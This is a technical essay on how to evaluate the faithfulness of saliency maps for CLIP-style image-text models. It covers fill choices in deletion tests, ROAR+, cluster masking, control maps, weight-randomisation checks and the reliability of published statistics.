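Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 then labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing, and these labels make some sense for a picture with black squares in it. When the researchers blacked out a random half of each ImageNet image, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The label also changed quickly when they removed the least salient patches first, so the cause was probably the black squares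 rather than the lost content.

Blacking out regions can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues computed saliency maps with LIME, which scores image regions by switching them on and off. They then blacked out the top-ranked regions in a ResNet's input images using four kinds of map: the ResNet's own, those from a ResNet trained with a different random seed, those from a vision transformer, and random ones. The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate with all four. When they tested a vision transformer and dropped patches instead of blacking them out, its predictions changed fastest with its own maps, and few changed with random maps.

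The fill also affects maps from methods that remove content, such as LIME and RISE. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps of the ResNet with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The regions agreed little more than those from random maps would.

These comparisons change both the network and the way of removing content, so they don't isolate the effect of the fill. Also, neither network is CLIP. The warning applies most directly to the ResNet versions of CLIP. For the transformer versions, the tester has to measure how large the effect is.

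A zero-shot classifier can score an image against any text, so the tester can check with little extra computation whether the fill itself affects the scores. The tester can add a prompt such as "a photo covered with black squares" and record the edited image's similarity to it at every step of the deletion test. If that similarity rises steadily while the similarity to "a photo of a duck" falls, the fill is probably causing part of the drop. The extra prompt should stay out of the softmax, because including it would change the class probabilities.

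### The outline of a hole

Removing all of a duck's pixels can leave a hole in the shape of a duck. Wang and colleagues credit Rong and colleagues with the argument that a mask's shape can leak information in this way. CLIP learned from images on the web, which probably include silhouettes and logos, so a black duck shape on water may still match "a photo of a duck" quite well. The deletion score would then be worse for a map that follows the duck's outline precisely than for one that covers the duck with a rough blob.

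Removing whole patches makes the shape of the removed region less revealing, because a 14 by 14 grid allows only a coarse outline of an object such as a duck. A fill that blends into its surroundings also helps.

### Black, mean colour, blur and noise

Setting pixels to zero produces a different colour depending on whether it is done before or after normalisation. CLIP's software normalises each image by subtracting an average colour and dividing by the standard deviation in each colour channel. Zero before this step is black, which is about 1.5 to 1.8 standard deviations below the average in each channel. Zero after it is the average colour, a brownish grey. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* uses zero after normalisation, which is meant to send no signal forward. However, the patch still has a token that contains its position, and other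 tokens can still attend to it.

"Mean colour" is ambiguous too. It can be one fixed colour for the whole dataset, the mean of the image, or the mean of each removed region. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden regions and found that giving each region its own mean colour hid less from the model than using a single colour for all of them. It hid even less as the regions became smaller. For CLIP, filling every 16-pixel patch with its own mean would turn the photograph into a mosaic of 14 by 14 squares, in which the blue water and the rough shape of the bird would still be visible.

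Blur has a similar weakness. It removes the fine detail of a bill, but blurred water is still a blue area in the right place. If the label depends on the water, a deletion test that uses blur may fail to show this. Random noise destroys colour and shape more thoroughly, but it adds a strong texture.

The arrangement of the removed pixels also matters. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that removing isolated pixels lowers the classifier's score by more than the loss of information alone would, and adds random masking to its tests for comparison. A map made of scattered dots can therefore get a good deletion score because removing those dots produces a stranger image than removing a compact region does.

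### Filling from the surroundings

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each missing pixel with an average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. Some neighbours are also missing, so the software solves a set of linear equations to calculate all the missing pixels together from the intact ones around the hole. This hides the edge of the hole, so a removed bill blends into the water behind it.

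ROAD works less well for a uniform background. If the test removes one patch of water from the middle of a lake, ROAD uses the neighbouring pixels to fill the hole with the colour of water. It therefore tends to understate the importance of large, even areas until the test has removed most of them.

Inpainting replaces the missing area with plausible new content. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a simple inpainting algorithm in its deletion tests to avoid visual artefacts. One of the methods it tested was Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty image to the real one. When the pixels this method ranked highest were removed first, the score still fell very fast and then stalled. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are small changes that mislead a network without removing much content. A smooth fill doesn't prevent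 them if the removed pixels are scattered.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the most salient patches to resemble the model's second-choice class, then measures how well this changes the prediction to that class. For duck against goose, this comes close to testing the margin, because it checks whether the marked patches are the ones that must change for the model to predict "goose".

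The generator draws some fine-grained classes badly, so the test uses only classes it can draw well. The test also repaints no more than half of the image, because beyond that the generator often adds a whole new object of the second class, which changes the label regardless of where the original evidence was. With a neutral prompt, the generator may instead restore the part that was removed, such as a duck's head.

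*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the ordinary fills but gives less weight to edited images that look unlike real ones. Applied to RISE on ResNet-50, this improved the deletion score from 0.411 to 0.354. The score improved proportionally more in a corrected version of the deletion test, from 0.256 to 0.192, but part of that improvement may come from using the same correction in both the map and the test.

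### Dropping patches

With a vision transformer, the tester can remove part of an image more directly, by deleting some of the patch tokens and running the model on the rest, as Jain and colleagues recommend. As more of the image was removed, their transformer with dropped patches kept its original label much longer than the ResNet did, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples where transformers classify images correctly after losing patches, while ResNet-50 predicts plausible but wrong classes.

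Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks on images with a random half of the patches removed. This changed the ResNet's behaviour greatly but the transformer's only slightly, so the original transformer probably already handled missing patches well. Their transformer was trained on labelled ImageNet classes, so anyone testing CLIP or SigLIP should check that the same holds for the exact model they use.

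Attention masking removes patches without deleting their tokens. It sets the attention scores of the chosen patches to minus infinity before the softmax, so their attention weights become zero. Masking them in every layer, for every token that could attend to them, gives the same result as dropping them, apart from rounding. Masking only the last layer is much weaker, because by then the other patches' tokens already contain information from the masked ones. In SigLIP, the mask must also cover the final pooling layer.

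Masking a patch removes its contribution and also raises the attention weights of the remaining patches, because the weights must still add up to one. In the three-patch example used earlier for Grad-ECLIP, masking the bill raises the head's weight from 0.119 to 0.982. The new score therefore reflects both the loss of the bill and any greater use of the head.

Dropping patches also doesn't remove the distribution shift completely. CLIP was trained on images with all their patches, so an image with only 20 of its 196 patches is far from its training data. The positions of the remaining patches also still show the outline of the removed region, though only coarsely.

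### Retraining the model: ROAR and ROAR+

Another response to the objection is to retrain the model on images with pixels removed. In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), Hooker and colleagues remove the most salient pixels from the training and test images, train a new model on the result, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on filled images, they should no longer be outside its training distribution. A large fall should then mean that the map had marked useful content.

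Wang and colleagues adapted this to CLIP as ROAR+, which they used to evaluate M2IB. It works as follows:

1. Split the image-text pairs into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
2. In each training image, replace the most salient quarter of the pixels with the image's mean colour. (For tests of text maps, replace the top half of the tokens with padding.)
3. Fine-tune CLIP on the damaged pairs with the same kind of loss as in its original training.
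4. Measure the loss $l_c$ on the intact validation pairs, and compare it with the loss $l_o$ after fine-tuning on undamaged pairs.

$$\text{ROAR+} = \frac{l_c - l_o}{l_o}$$

A higher value is better. They ran this on 2,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions and 500 from MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with descriptions of the findings. For MS-CXR, they used a version of CLIP already fine-tuned on radiology. The table gives the results for image maps next to the drop in confidence from the previous section. A lower drop is better. All values are percentages.

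| Method | Conceptual Captions, drop | Conceptual Captions, ROAR+ | MS-CXR, drop | MS-CXR, ROAR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2IB | 1.11 | 10.59 | 0.55 | 38.70 |
| GAME | 1.63 | 7.66 | 1.87 | 24.42 |
| Plain gradients | 1.99 | 6.88 | 0.81 | 25.46 |
| RISE | 1.12 | 3.15 | 3.94 | 16.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.96 | 2.29 | 2.76 | 3.54 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.94 | 1.56 | 2.37 | 12.67 |

M2IB ranks first on every measure here, but the ranking of the other methods changes. On Conceptual Captions, RISE nearly ties with M2IB on the drop in confidence but falls far behind on ROAR+. On MS-CXR, RISE is last on one measure and fourth on the other. Besides using different fills, the measures differ in that the drop in confidence keeps the salient content and ROAR+ removes it. The results still show that a ranking can depend heavily on the method of removal. For text, M2IB leads clearly on Conceptual Captions (60.41%,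 against 53.57% for GAME) but only narrowly on MS-CXR (16.31%, against 15.79% for plain gradients), where the difference is smaller than the standard errors.

Wang and colleagues also propose using ROAR+ to choose M2IB's settings. If they chose the settings for these results that way, M2IB had an advantage over methods that were not tuned for the test.

Another weakness of ROAR+ comes from validating on intact images. In ROAR, Hooker and colleagues damaged the test images as well as the training images, so the two matched. Wang and colleagues leave the validation images intact so that every method faces the same validation set. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model now trains on images with holes and is tested on images without them. If the shape of the holes gives clues to the caption, the model can learn to rely on those clues and then do worse without them. A leaky map could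 get a better ROAR+ score for this reason.

### A retrained model is a different model

Both versions have a deeper problem, because a saliency map explains a particular set of weights and retraining changes them. For example, the water ouzel label seemed to depend on the water. A faithful map would mark the water, so ROAR would remove it from every training image. The retrained model would then learn to recognise the bird instead, and its accuracy would hardly fall. ROAR would therefore give a poor score to a map that described the original model correctly.

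ROAR measures how much useful information the removed pixels held for any model that could learn from the rest. This is useful to know about a dataset, but it is weak evidence for a claim about a zero-shot classifier. Fine-tuning on the test domain also means that the classifier is no longer zero-shot. ROAR+ starts from CLIP's own weights and uses few examples, so its model probably stays closer to the original than one trained from scratch, but the score does not measure how close.

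### CCI: masking one cluster at a time

Agarwal and colleagues build attention masking into the map itself. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), produced the water map of the water ouzel. It has four steps:

1. Run the image through CLIP and group the final patch embeddings into $K$ clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar vectors together. Their illustration uses $K = 7$.
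2. For each cluster $k$, mask its patches in every layer and every attention head, and compute the new similarity $s_k$.
3. Record the drop $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$, where $s$ is the original similarity.
4. Divide each drop by the sum of all the drops, and give the result to every patch in the cluster.

$$w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

CLIP's score doesn't use the final patch embeddings, but this method uses them only to group patches and measures importance by running the model. A bad grouping can still make the map wrong. If a patch of sky has picked up information about the bird, K-means may put it in the bird's cluster, and it will then get the bird's weight.

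On the ImageNet validation set, with maps of the true label and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, CCI had a top-1 deletion score of 0.181, against 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP. Its insertion score was 0.418, against 0.384. For captions from COCO, CCI roughly halved Grad-ECLIP's deletion scores, while its lead on insertion was modest:

| COCO test | Grad-ECLIP | CCI |
|---|---|---|
| Image retrieval, deletion (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.065 |
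| Caption retrieval, deletion (lower is better) | 0.155 | 0.068 |
| Image retrieval, insertion (higher is better) | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| Caption retrieval, insertion (higher is better) | 0.206 | 0.222 |

Agarwal and colleagues probably copied the other methods' ImageNet scores from the earlier Grad-ECLIP study, so those methods may not have gone through the same test. The scores all match after rounding to three decimals, and a fresh run with new random noise would be unlikely to reproduce every number. Both studies use the same model, images, step size of 0.5% and 100 steps, but the comparison is fair only if they also filled the removed areas and enlarged the maps in the same way. The deletion gap is large enough that it may well remain in a rerun, but anyone relying on it should first run Grad-ECLIP and CCI through the same code.

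Flat maps don't necessarily cause a poor deletion score. CCI's maps are even flatter than CLIP Surgery's, with only one value per cluster before enlargement, yet they have the best deletion score. This makes it more likely that CLIP Surgery scores poorly because it misses evidence outside the object, unless a difference in the fill explains the gap between the two methods.

### What CCI's weights mean

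Masking a cluster can raise the similarity, for instance when its patches show something that conflicts with the prompt. The drop is then negative, and the published formula has no rule for negative drops. Two examples with three clusters show what happens.

| Cluster | Drop, example 1 | Weight | Drop, example 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Water | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | −1 |
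| Boat | −0.02 | −1 | −0.03 | 3 |

In the first example the order is right, but one weight is 150%, so the weights can't be read as shares. In the second, the drops add up to a negative number, and dividing by it reverses the order. The boat, which counted against the label, becomes the most important part of the map. If the sum is close to zero, the weights become huge. Ranking the clusters by their raw drops or dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids these problems.

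The division also hides how large the effects were. Total drops of 0.002 and 0.2 can produce the same map, even though the masking hardly affected the score in the first case. A published CCI map should therefore come with its raw drops.

Cluster size also affects the ranking. If masking 100 patches of water lowers the similarity by 0.02 and masking 4 patches of bill lowers it by 0.015, every water patch ranks above every bill patch, even though the bill has almost 19 times the effect per patch. Masking one cluster at a time also understates a cluster's importance when another cluster can substitute for it. In the earlier example, hiding either the bill or the water lowered the similarity by 0.01, while hiding both lowered it by 0.08. CCI would assign 0.01 to each and rank reeds with a drop of 0.02 above both.

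### Testing a map on random masks

In a deletion test, each saliency map determines which parts of the image are removed, so one map may score better than another because of the shapes of its holes. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders* avoids this problem in a test of FIxLIP, its method for scoring pairs of words and image regions. The test hides random sets of tokens and checks whether the explanation predicts the resulting image-text similarity.

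Let $M$ be the set of tokens that stay visible out of $n$, and let $\nu(M)$ be the similarity that the model then gives. The explanation predicts a value $\hat\nu(M)$. For a saliency map, this is a constant plus the heat of all the visible tokens. An explanation that scores pairs also adds the values of all visible pairs. The error, which the paper calls $p$-faithfulness, is

$$\mathfrak{F}_p = \sum_{M} p^{|M|}(1-p)^{\,n-|M|}\,\big(\nu(M) - \hat\nu(M)\big)^2$$

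Here $p$ is the chance that each token stays visible. A high $p$ gives more weight to lightly masked inputs, which are closer to the training data. Running all $2^n$ masks is infeasible, so the test uses a random sample.

Setting $p = 0.5$ gives every mask the same weight but doesn't test all degrees of masking equally. For an image with 196 patches, about 95% of the masks keep between 84 and 112 patches. With $p = 0.7$, most keep between 124 and 150. To learn how the model behaves when only a tenth of the image is missing, the tester would need $p = 0.9$.

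Most saliency maps don't use the same scale as the similarity, so the squared error would be meaningless for them. The paper instead uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted and actual similarities. A value of 1 means the map puts all the masks in the right order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The researchers tested 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO with 1,000 masks each. The rival methods, including GAME and Grad-ECLIP, reached only about 0.5.

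FIxLIP did better, which is expected because it minimises this error. The figure for the other methods is more informative, but it probably understates how well their image maps work. The masks hide words as well as patches, and a method that computes its image and text maps separately gives no common scale for adding them. The 1,000 pairs also had the highest similarity in the test set, so the result may not hold for poor matches. A test of the image map alone should keep the prompt intact and hide only patches.

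The experiments also measured how the amount of masking affects an explanation of CLIP. In deletion and insertion tests, FIxLIP fitted with $p = 0.7$ did better while less than half of the input was missing, and the version fitted with $p = 0.3$ did better beyond that point. The version fitted to light masking still predicted CLIP's outputs under heavy masking fairly well, but the version fitted to heavy masking was much worse at predicting them under light masking. On SigLIP 2, the shape of the curves also changed gradually with $p$. An explanation can thus be accurate for nearly intact images and poor for nearly empty ones, and averaging over a whole deletion curve hides this difference.

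Random masks also save computation. The masked images don't depend on the map, so 1,000 runs of the image encoder are enough to test any number of methods on one photograph. However, random masks rarely remove a whole object. If a bill covers four patches, a mask with $p = 0.7$ hides all four less than 1% of the time, so evidence spread over several patches may seem unimportant.

### Which operators to use

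No way of removing content is neutral, so a claim of faithfulness needs several that fail in different ways.

| Operator | What can remain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Outline of the hole | The black shapes suggest other classes |
| Fixed mean colour | Outline of the hole | Weaker edges than black, but still a visible grey shape |
| Blur, or each region's own mean | Colour and layout | Broad evidence such as water survives |
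| Noise | Outline of the hole | The texture affects the score |
| Neighbour filling (ROAD) | Colours from around the hole | Even backgrounds grow back |
| Inpainting | Whatever the generator paints | It may restore the object or add a new one |
| Dropping or masking patches | Positions of the missing patches | Few patches left is an unfamiliar input, and it does not work for ResNet encoders |

For CLIP's vision transformers and SigLIP, attention masking in all layers is a good main removal method, with a fixed mean colour and neighbour filling as alternatives. For the ResNet versions of CLIP, neighbour filling can be the main method, with a fixed mean colour and noise as alternatives. Inpainting suits narrower questions, such as which patches would have to change for the classifier to choose "goose". The tester should name the main method before seeing any scores and report the results of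 the others in full, because averaging across methods hides differences between their results.

Deletion and insertion should use the same removal operator. When the insertion test shows the top 50 patches and the deletion test leaves only the bottom 50, both images are missing the same number of patches. Any drop in score that depends only on how much is missing is then the same in both, and cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) describe the same pairing as "remove least/most important first". Subtracting doesn't cancel drops that depend on the shape of the holes, and it doesn't work if one test uses noise and the other a blank canvas.

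When the operators disagree, the pattern often suggests why. If masking the water patches lowers the margin of "water ouzel" over its rival but blurring them does not, the label probably depends on the water's colour or layout, which blur preserves. If neighbour filling also has no effect, the tester should look at the edited picture, since the fill may have recreated the lake. If filling with black lowers the score sharply but masking hardly does, the black shapes are probably the cause, and the prompt about black squares can help confirm this.

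It is harder to resolve cases where the removal operators rank the saliency methods differently. If Grad-ECLIP beats GAME under all three operators, the choice of fill does not explain its lead. If it wins with mean colour but loses with masking, and the edited images don't show why, the study has no basis for calling either method more faithful. It can still report that Grad-ECLIP better predicts the effect of filling patches with the mean colour, while GAME better predicts the effect of masking them.

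## Checking the scores with control maps, randomised models and statistics

A deletion or insertion score means little by itself, because it depends on the images and the classifier as well as the map. If a classifier can recognise a duck from almost any quarter of the picture, every map will get a high insertion score. The tester therefore needs to compare each map's score with that of a control map, made without information from the model, on the same images.

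Two recent papers on conventional classifiers show why insertion scores need to be compared with the score of a random pixel order. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves, reports insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925 for two mapping methods, but a random order scored 0.902. Leaves fill most of those pictures, so almost any restored pixels show some leaf. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a lower score for Grad-CAM, 0.888, but a random order scored only 0.605. Grad-CAM's gain over chance was therefore 0.283 on the hand signs, compared with 0.030 for the better leaf method.

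Random maps sometimes score better than real saliency methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared many mapping methods on VGG16. A random map scored 3.57 on selectivity, where lower is better, ahead of Integrated Gradients (4.84), occlusion (5.21) and Grad-CAM++ (5.96). Four of the six variants of the paper's own methods also did worse than random, although the best scored 2.73. Integrated Gradients did beat the random map on another measure, pixel flipping. In tests on video, *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) also found that random maps outscored some real methods under certain versions of the area-under-the-curve measure.

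A method may score worse than a random map because the method is bad, or because the deletion test favours the scattered holes that random maps leave. The random control should therefore be as coarse as the maps it is compared with. For CLIP's vision transformers, that means shuffling whole patches.

### Six controls

| Control map | How to make it | What it may mean if the tested map does no better |
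|---|---|---|
| Random order | Shuffle the patches many times | The ranking contains no measurable information about the score |
| Centre blob | Let the heat fall with distance from the centre | The map only reflects the habit of putting the subject in the middle |
| Edge detector | Trace outlines from the pixels alone | The map only marks where the image has detail |
| Object mask | Rank the outlined object first, in random order inside and outside it | The map adds nothing to knowing where the object is |
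| Map of another image | Use the same method and prompt on another photograph of the class | The map reflects a typical layout or fixed habits of the method |
| Map of another class | Use the same method and photograph with a rival's prompt | The map marks what is prominent to the model, whatever the class |

For a single image, the random orders also give a simple significance test. If $b$ of $R$ random orders score at least as well as the map, then

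$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

One random order is not enough, because it may put the duck's bill first by chance. With 99 random orders, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.01.

Comparisons with the object mask need more careful interpretation because the mask uses human knowledge. If a label depends on the whole bird, a map may be faithful even if it does no better than the mask. If the label depends on the water, as it seemed to for the water ouzel, a faithful map should clearly beat the mask. The comparison matters most when a map is said to highlight part of an object, such as the wing markings that separate two species.

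The other-class control works best when the target score is a margin. Water raises the similarity to both "duck" and "goose", so faithful similarity maps for the two classes may be nearly identical and score equally well. Faithful margin maps, by contrast, should rank the evidence in roughly opposite orders. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes a related control that averages a method's maps over all output classes. The averaged maps use absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class both count.

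In their main comparisons, Zhao and colleagues include rollout and last-layer attention, which ignore the prompt, but no random, centre or edge control. Grad-ECLIP scores higher than rollout, which suggests that its maps contain more than the prompt-free attention pattern. It is still unclear how much of its score a centred blob would achieve, which matters because the object in ImageNet photographs is often near the centre.

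### Replacing trained weights with random ones

While control maps test the score, the randomisation check tests whether a mapping method's maps change when the model loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two forms of this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In cascading randomisation, they replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, then the next layer's as well, and so on down to the input. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. After each step, they made a new map and measured its similarity to the original.

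Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced maps that barely changed even when all the weights were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result on Inception v3, a conventional classifier. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But when the values kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies the input by gradients, so the shapes in the photograph survive in the map even when the gradients are random. Many CLIP methods discard negative values, which hides this kind of change, so the tester should save the signed values first.

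Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normal networks. The equivalent for CLIP would be training on shuffled captions, which is impractical with 400 million pairs, so replacing weights is the realistic option.

### Applying the check to two encoders

CLIP has several sets of weights to randomise, and each one tests something different. Let $z$ be the class token's final vector and $W$ the projection that turns it into the image embedding. The similarity is then

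$$s = \frac{t \cdot Wz}{\lVert t \rVert\,\lVert Wz \rVert} = \frac{(W^{\top}t)\cdot z}{\lVert t \rVert\,\lVert Wz \rVert}$$

- **Text encoder.** Random weights here leave the image embedding unchanged and replace only $t$. The map should change, because it now explains a match with a meaningless direction. Rollout cannot pass, since its formula contains no prompt. Shuffling the entries of the trained prompt embedding is a cheap alternative.
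- **Projection layer.** A random $W$ turns $W^{\top}t$ into a random direction. Apart from the normalisation, this is nearly the same test as a random $t$, because all the visual features in $z$ are still the trained ones.
- **Image encoder.** Random weights from the last layer down to the first remove the trained features. Any structure left in the map comes from the photograph or from the network's design.

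Passing the text and projection checks shows only that a method uses the direction of the prompt's embedding. MaskCLIP would pass both even though it leaves out the attention weights, so the image-encoder check is essential. For SigLIP, the pooling layer also needs its own check.

Wang and colleagues applied the check to M2IB, their method that adds noise at one layer. They compared maps from a CLIP model fine-tuned on chest X-rays, the original CLIP, a model with a random projection, models with weights randomised from the last layer down to a given layer, and a fully random model. The maps changed, and the authors conclude that M2IB passes. Randomising layer 9, where they had added the noise, and the layers before it appeared to change the maps more than randomising the later layers.

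This may be because, in M2IB's formula, the penalty for letting information through depends on the activations at layer 9 and not on anything above that layer. Part of what shapes the map therefore stays the same until the randomisation reaches layer 9.

The published check relies on example maps. M2IB uses random noise, so its maps may differ between two runs on the same trained model. A stronger check would measure how similar the maps from two such runs are, then show that maps from the trained and randomised models are much less similar.

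Grad-ECLIP provides an unplanned version of this check, because it merges the attention heads in CLIP's last layer, which damages the model. Cui and Fan scored two photographs against their own captions and each other's. The original CLIP gave the correct pairs 29.10 and 35.06 and the wrong pairs 16.26 and 14.11. The altered model gave the correct pairs 17.55 and 17.50, but gave one wrong pair a higher score, 22.53. Its maps still looked convincing. Two photographs are a small sample, but if a map looks equally good when the model can no longer match the caption, it is poor evidence of how the model matches it.

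### Why a bigger change is not a better result

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) explains why methods can't be reliably ranked by how much their maps change when the model is randomised. Binder, Weber and colleagues tested three conventional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the most salient regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation predicted the fall in the class score much better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did, even though it does badly on the randomisation check.

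One cause is the similarity measure. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ window by window and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps in the window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A program that ignores the model and draws a new random map each time would get a nearly perfect result.

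The other cause is that a partly randomised network may still behave much like the original. Binder and colleagues gave one layer of ResNet-34 random weights and found that the class scores before and after were strongly correlated. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so much of the signal bypassed the random weights. A faithful map should then hardly change. Even without skip connections, features with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly when the layers above them are random, and parts of the image that don't affect the lower layers' output remain irrelevant.

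CLIP's vision transformers also have skip connections around every attention layer and feed-forward block, so the tester should measure how much the randomisation changed the model, for example by correlating an image's similarities to several hundred prompts before and after. If the correlation is still 0.9, a similar map is no cause for concern. If it is near zero and the map has not changed, the saliency method has failed.

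Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two distributions of random weights, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome can depend on how the weights are drawn. A report should therefore state the method used.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation check only as a yes-or-no test. A method that fails is unsuitable for explaining what the model has learned. Passing shows only that the weights affect the map, so a method could pass and still explain the wrong target score, leave out half the evidence or describe an altered model.

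### Can the tests themselves be trusted?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, turned the question round and examined the tests. A valid test must at least be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. They borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters agree. Each image acts as a rater that ranks the mapping methods, and Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

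$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones.

They applied this to a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They compared four mapping methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. One test removed the most salient pixels first, another removed the least salient first, and a third correlated each pixel's saliency with the effect of changing that pixel alone. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or a random colour.

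The highest alpha, 0.48, came from removing the 100 most salient pixels and filling them with the mean colour. This is well below 0.65, which is given as a common threshold for reliability. Excluding the edge detector, whose consistently low rank made the results more similar across images, lowered alpha to 0.37, and also replacing the mean colour with random colours lowered it to 0.13.

The average rankings were not stable either. When the most salient pixels were replaced first, a method that multiplies the gradient by the input ranked highest with the mean colour as the replacement, but SHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least salient pixels were replaced first, the edge detector was among the best, which revealed a weakness in the test because the edge detector is a control that does not use the model. Edge detectors give low values to large areas of even colour, and filling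 those areas with the mean colour removes little that the network needs.

Scores from the different tests also correlated poorly. Across images, the correlation between scores from removing the most salient pixels first and scores from removing the least salient first ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the method, so the two tests do not reliably measure the same property.

An average can be right even when alpha is low. With two methods, if one wins on a share $p$ of the images, alpha is close to $(2p-1)^2$. A method that wins on 55% of 50,000 images almost certainly has a real advantage in how often it wins, yet alpha is only 0.01, and the result is nearly useless for choosing a map for the next photograph. An alpha of 0.65 would require winning on about 90% of images. The average is useful for choosing a default method, but alpha matters when someone has to trust one particular map.

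Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration of what can happen, because they tested one network on one dataset. Later, *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* also found that different versions of the area-under-the-curve measure rank methods inconsistently. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) leaves out the random baseline when it correlates different measures, which avoids the kind of inflation that the edge detector caused in alpha.

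*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes making the rankings more consistent by changing how the classifier is trained. This may help people who build benchmarks, but it does not help explain an existing CLIP model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) repeats the warning that reliability does not guarantee validity. A test that always rewards the broadest map could have an alpha of 1 while measuring only breadth.

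### What the published p-values compare

Zhao and colleagues report $p < 0.001$ for most of Grad-ECLIP's leads. Their paired t-tests compare the two best methods by pairing the values at the same step on each method's curve. Every point on an ImageNet curve is an average over 50,000 images, so the test does not measure how the difference varies from image to image. Neighbouring steps are also far from independent, because they use the same images with only another 0.5% removed.

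Suppose one curve is 0.001 above the other on average, and the gap varies between steps with a standard deviation of 0.001. With 100 steps, the t-value is 10 and $p$ is far below 0.001. Halving the step size gives 200 pairs and a t-value of about 14, so the result appears stronger even though the images are the same. The same procedure has only five pairs in the word-deletion tests.

Some of the conclusions still hold. On ImageNet, each image's score lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between two methods on one image lies between −1 and 1. The standard deviation of these differences therefore can't exceed 1, and with 50,000 images the standard error of the average difference is at most about 0.0045. Grad-ECLIP's lead over MaskCLIP on deletion was 0.039, more than eight times that limit. Its lead over CLIP Surgery on insertion was 0.001, which could easily be chance, and the paper's own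 test also found no significant difference.

Wang and colleagues report standard errors over ten repeated runs, or five for the retraining test. For M2IB, similarity rose for 41.55% of web images, with a standard error of 0.19 points. But the choice of 2,000 images alone would give this percentage a standard error of about 1.1 points. The runs therefore probably reused the same images, and the published error leaves out most of the uncertainty about new ones. M2IB's lead of 4.14 points over GAME still looks real, but the small published errors make it look much more certain than it is.

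### A better procedure

The image should be the unit of comparison. For each image $i$, the tester subtracts method B's result from method A's:

$$d_i = (I_i^A - D_i^A) - (I_i^B - D_i^B)$$

where $I$ and $D$ are the insertion and deletion scores. If the recorded score is accuracy, an image's insertion score is simply the share of steps at which the label was right. This needs no extra runs of the model, as long as the software saves the result for each image.

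1. Plot the distribution of $d_i$, and report its mean and the share of images on which A wins. If A wins by 0.02 on 90 images and loses by 0.15 on 10, the mean is only 0.003, which hides both facts.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the images, with repetition allowed, and compute the mean again. Do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the means form a bootstrap interval.
3. If the claim should hold for new classes, draw whole classes instead of single images, because photographs of one class tend to behave alike.
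4. Repeat any step that involves chance, such as noise fills or M2IB's optimisation, with several random seeds, and average within each image before step 2.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons. Among 20 comparisons with no real differences, one will on average reach $p < 0.05$.
6. Compute separate intervals for each model and dataset.

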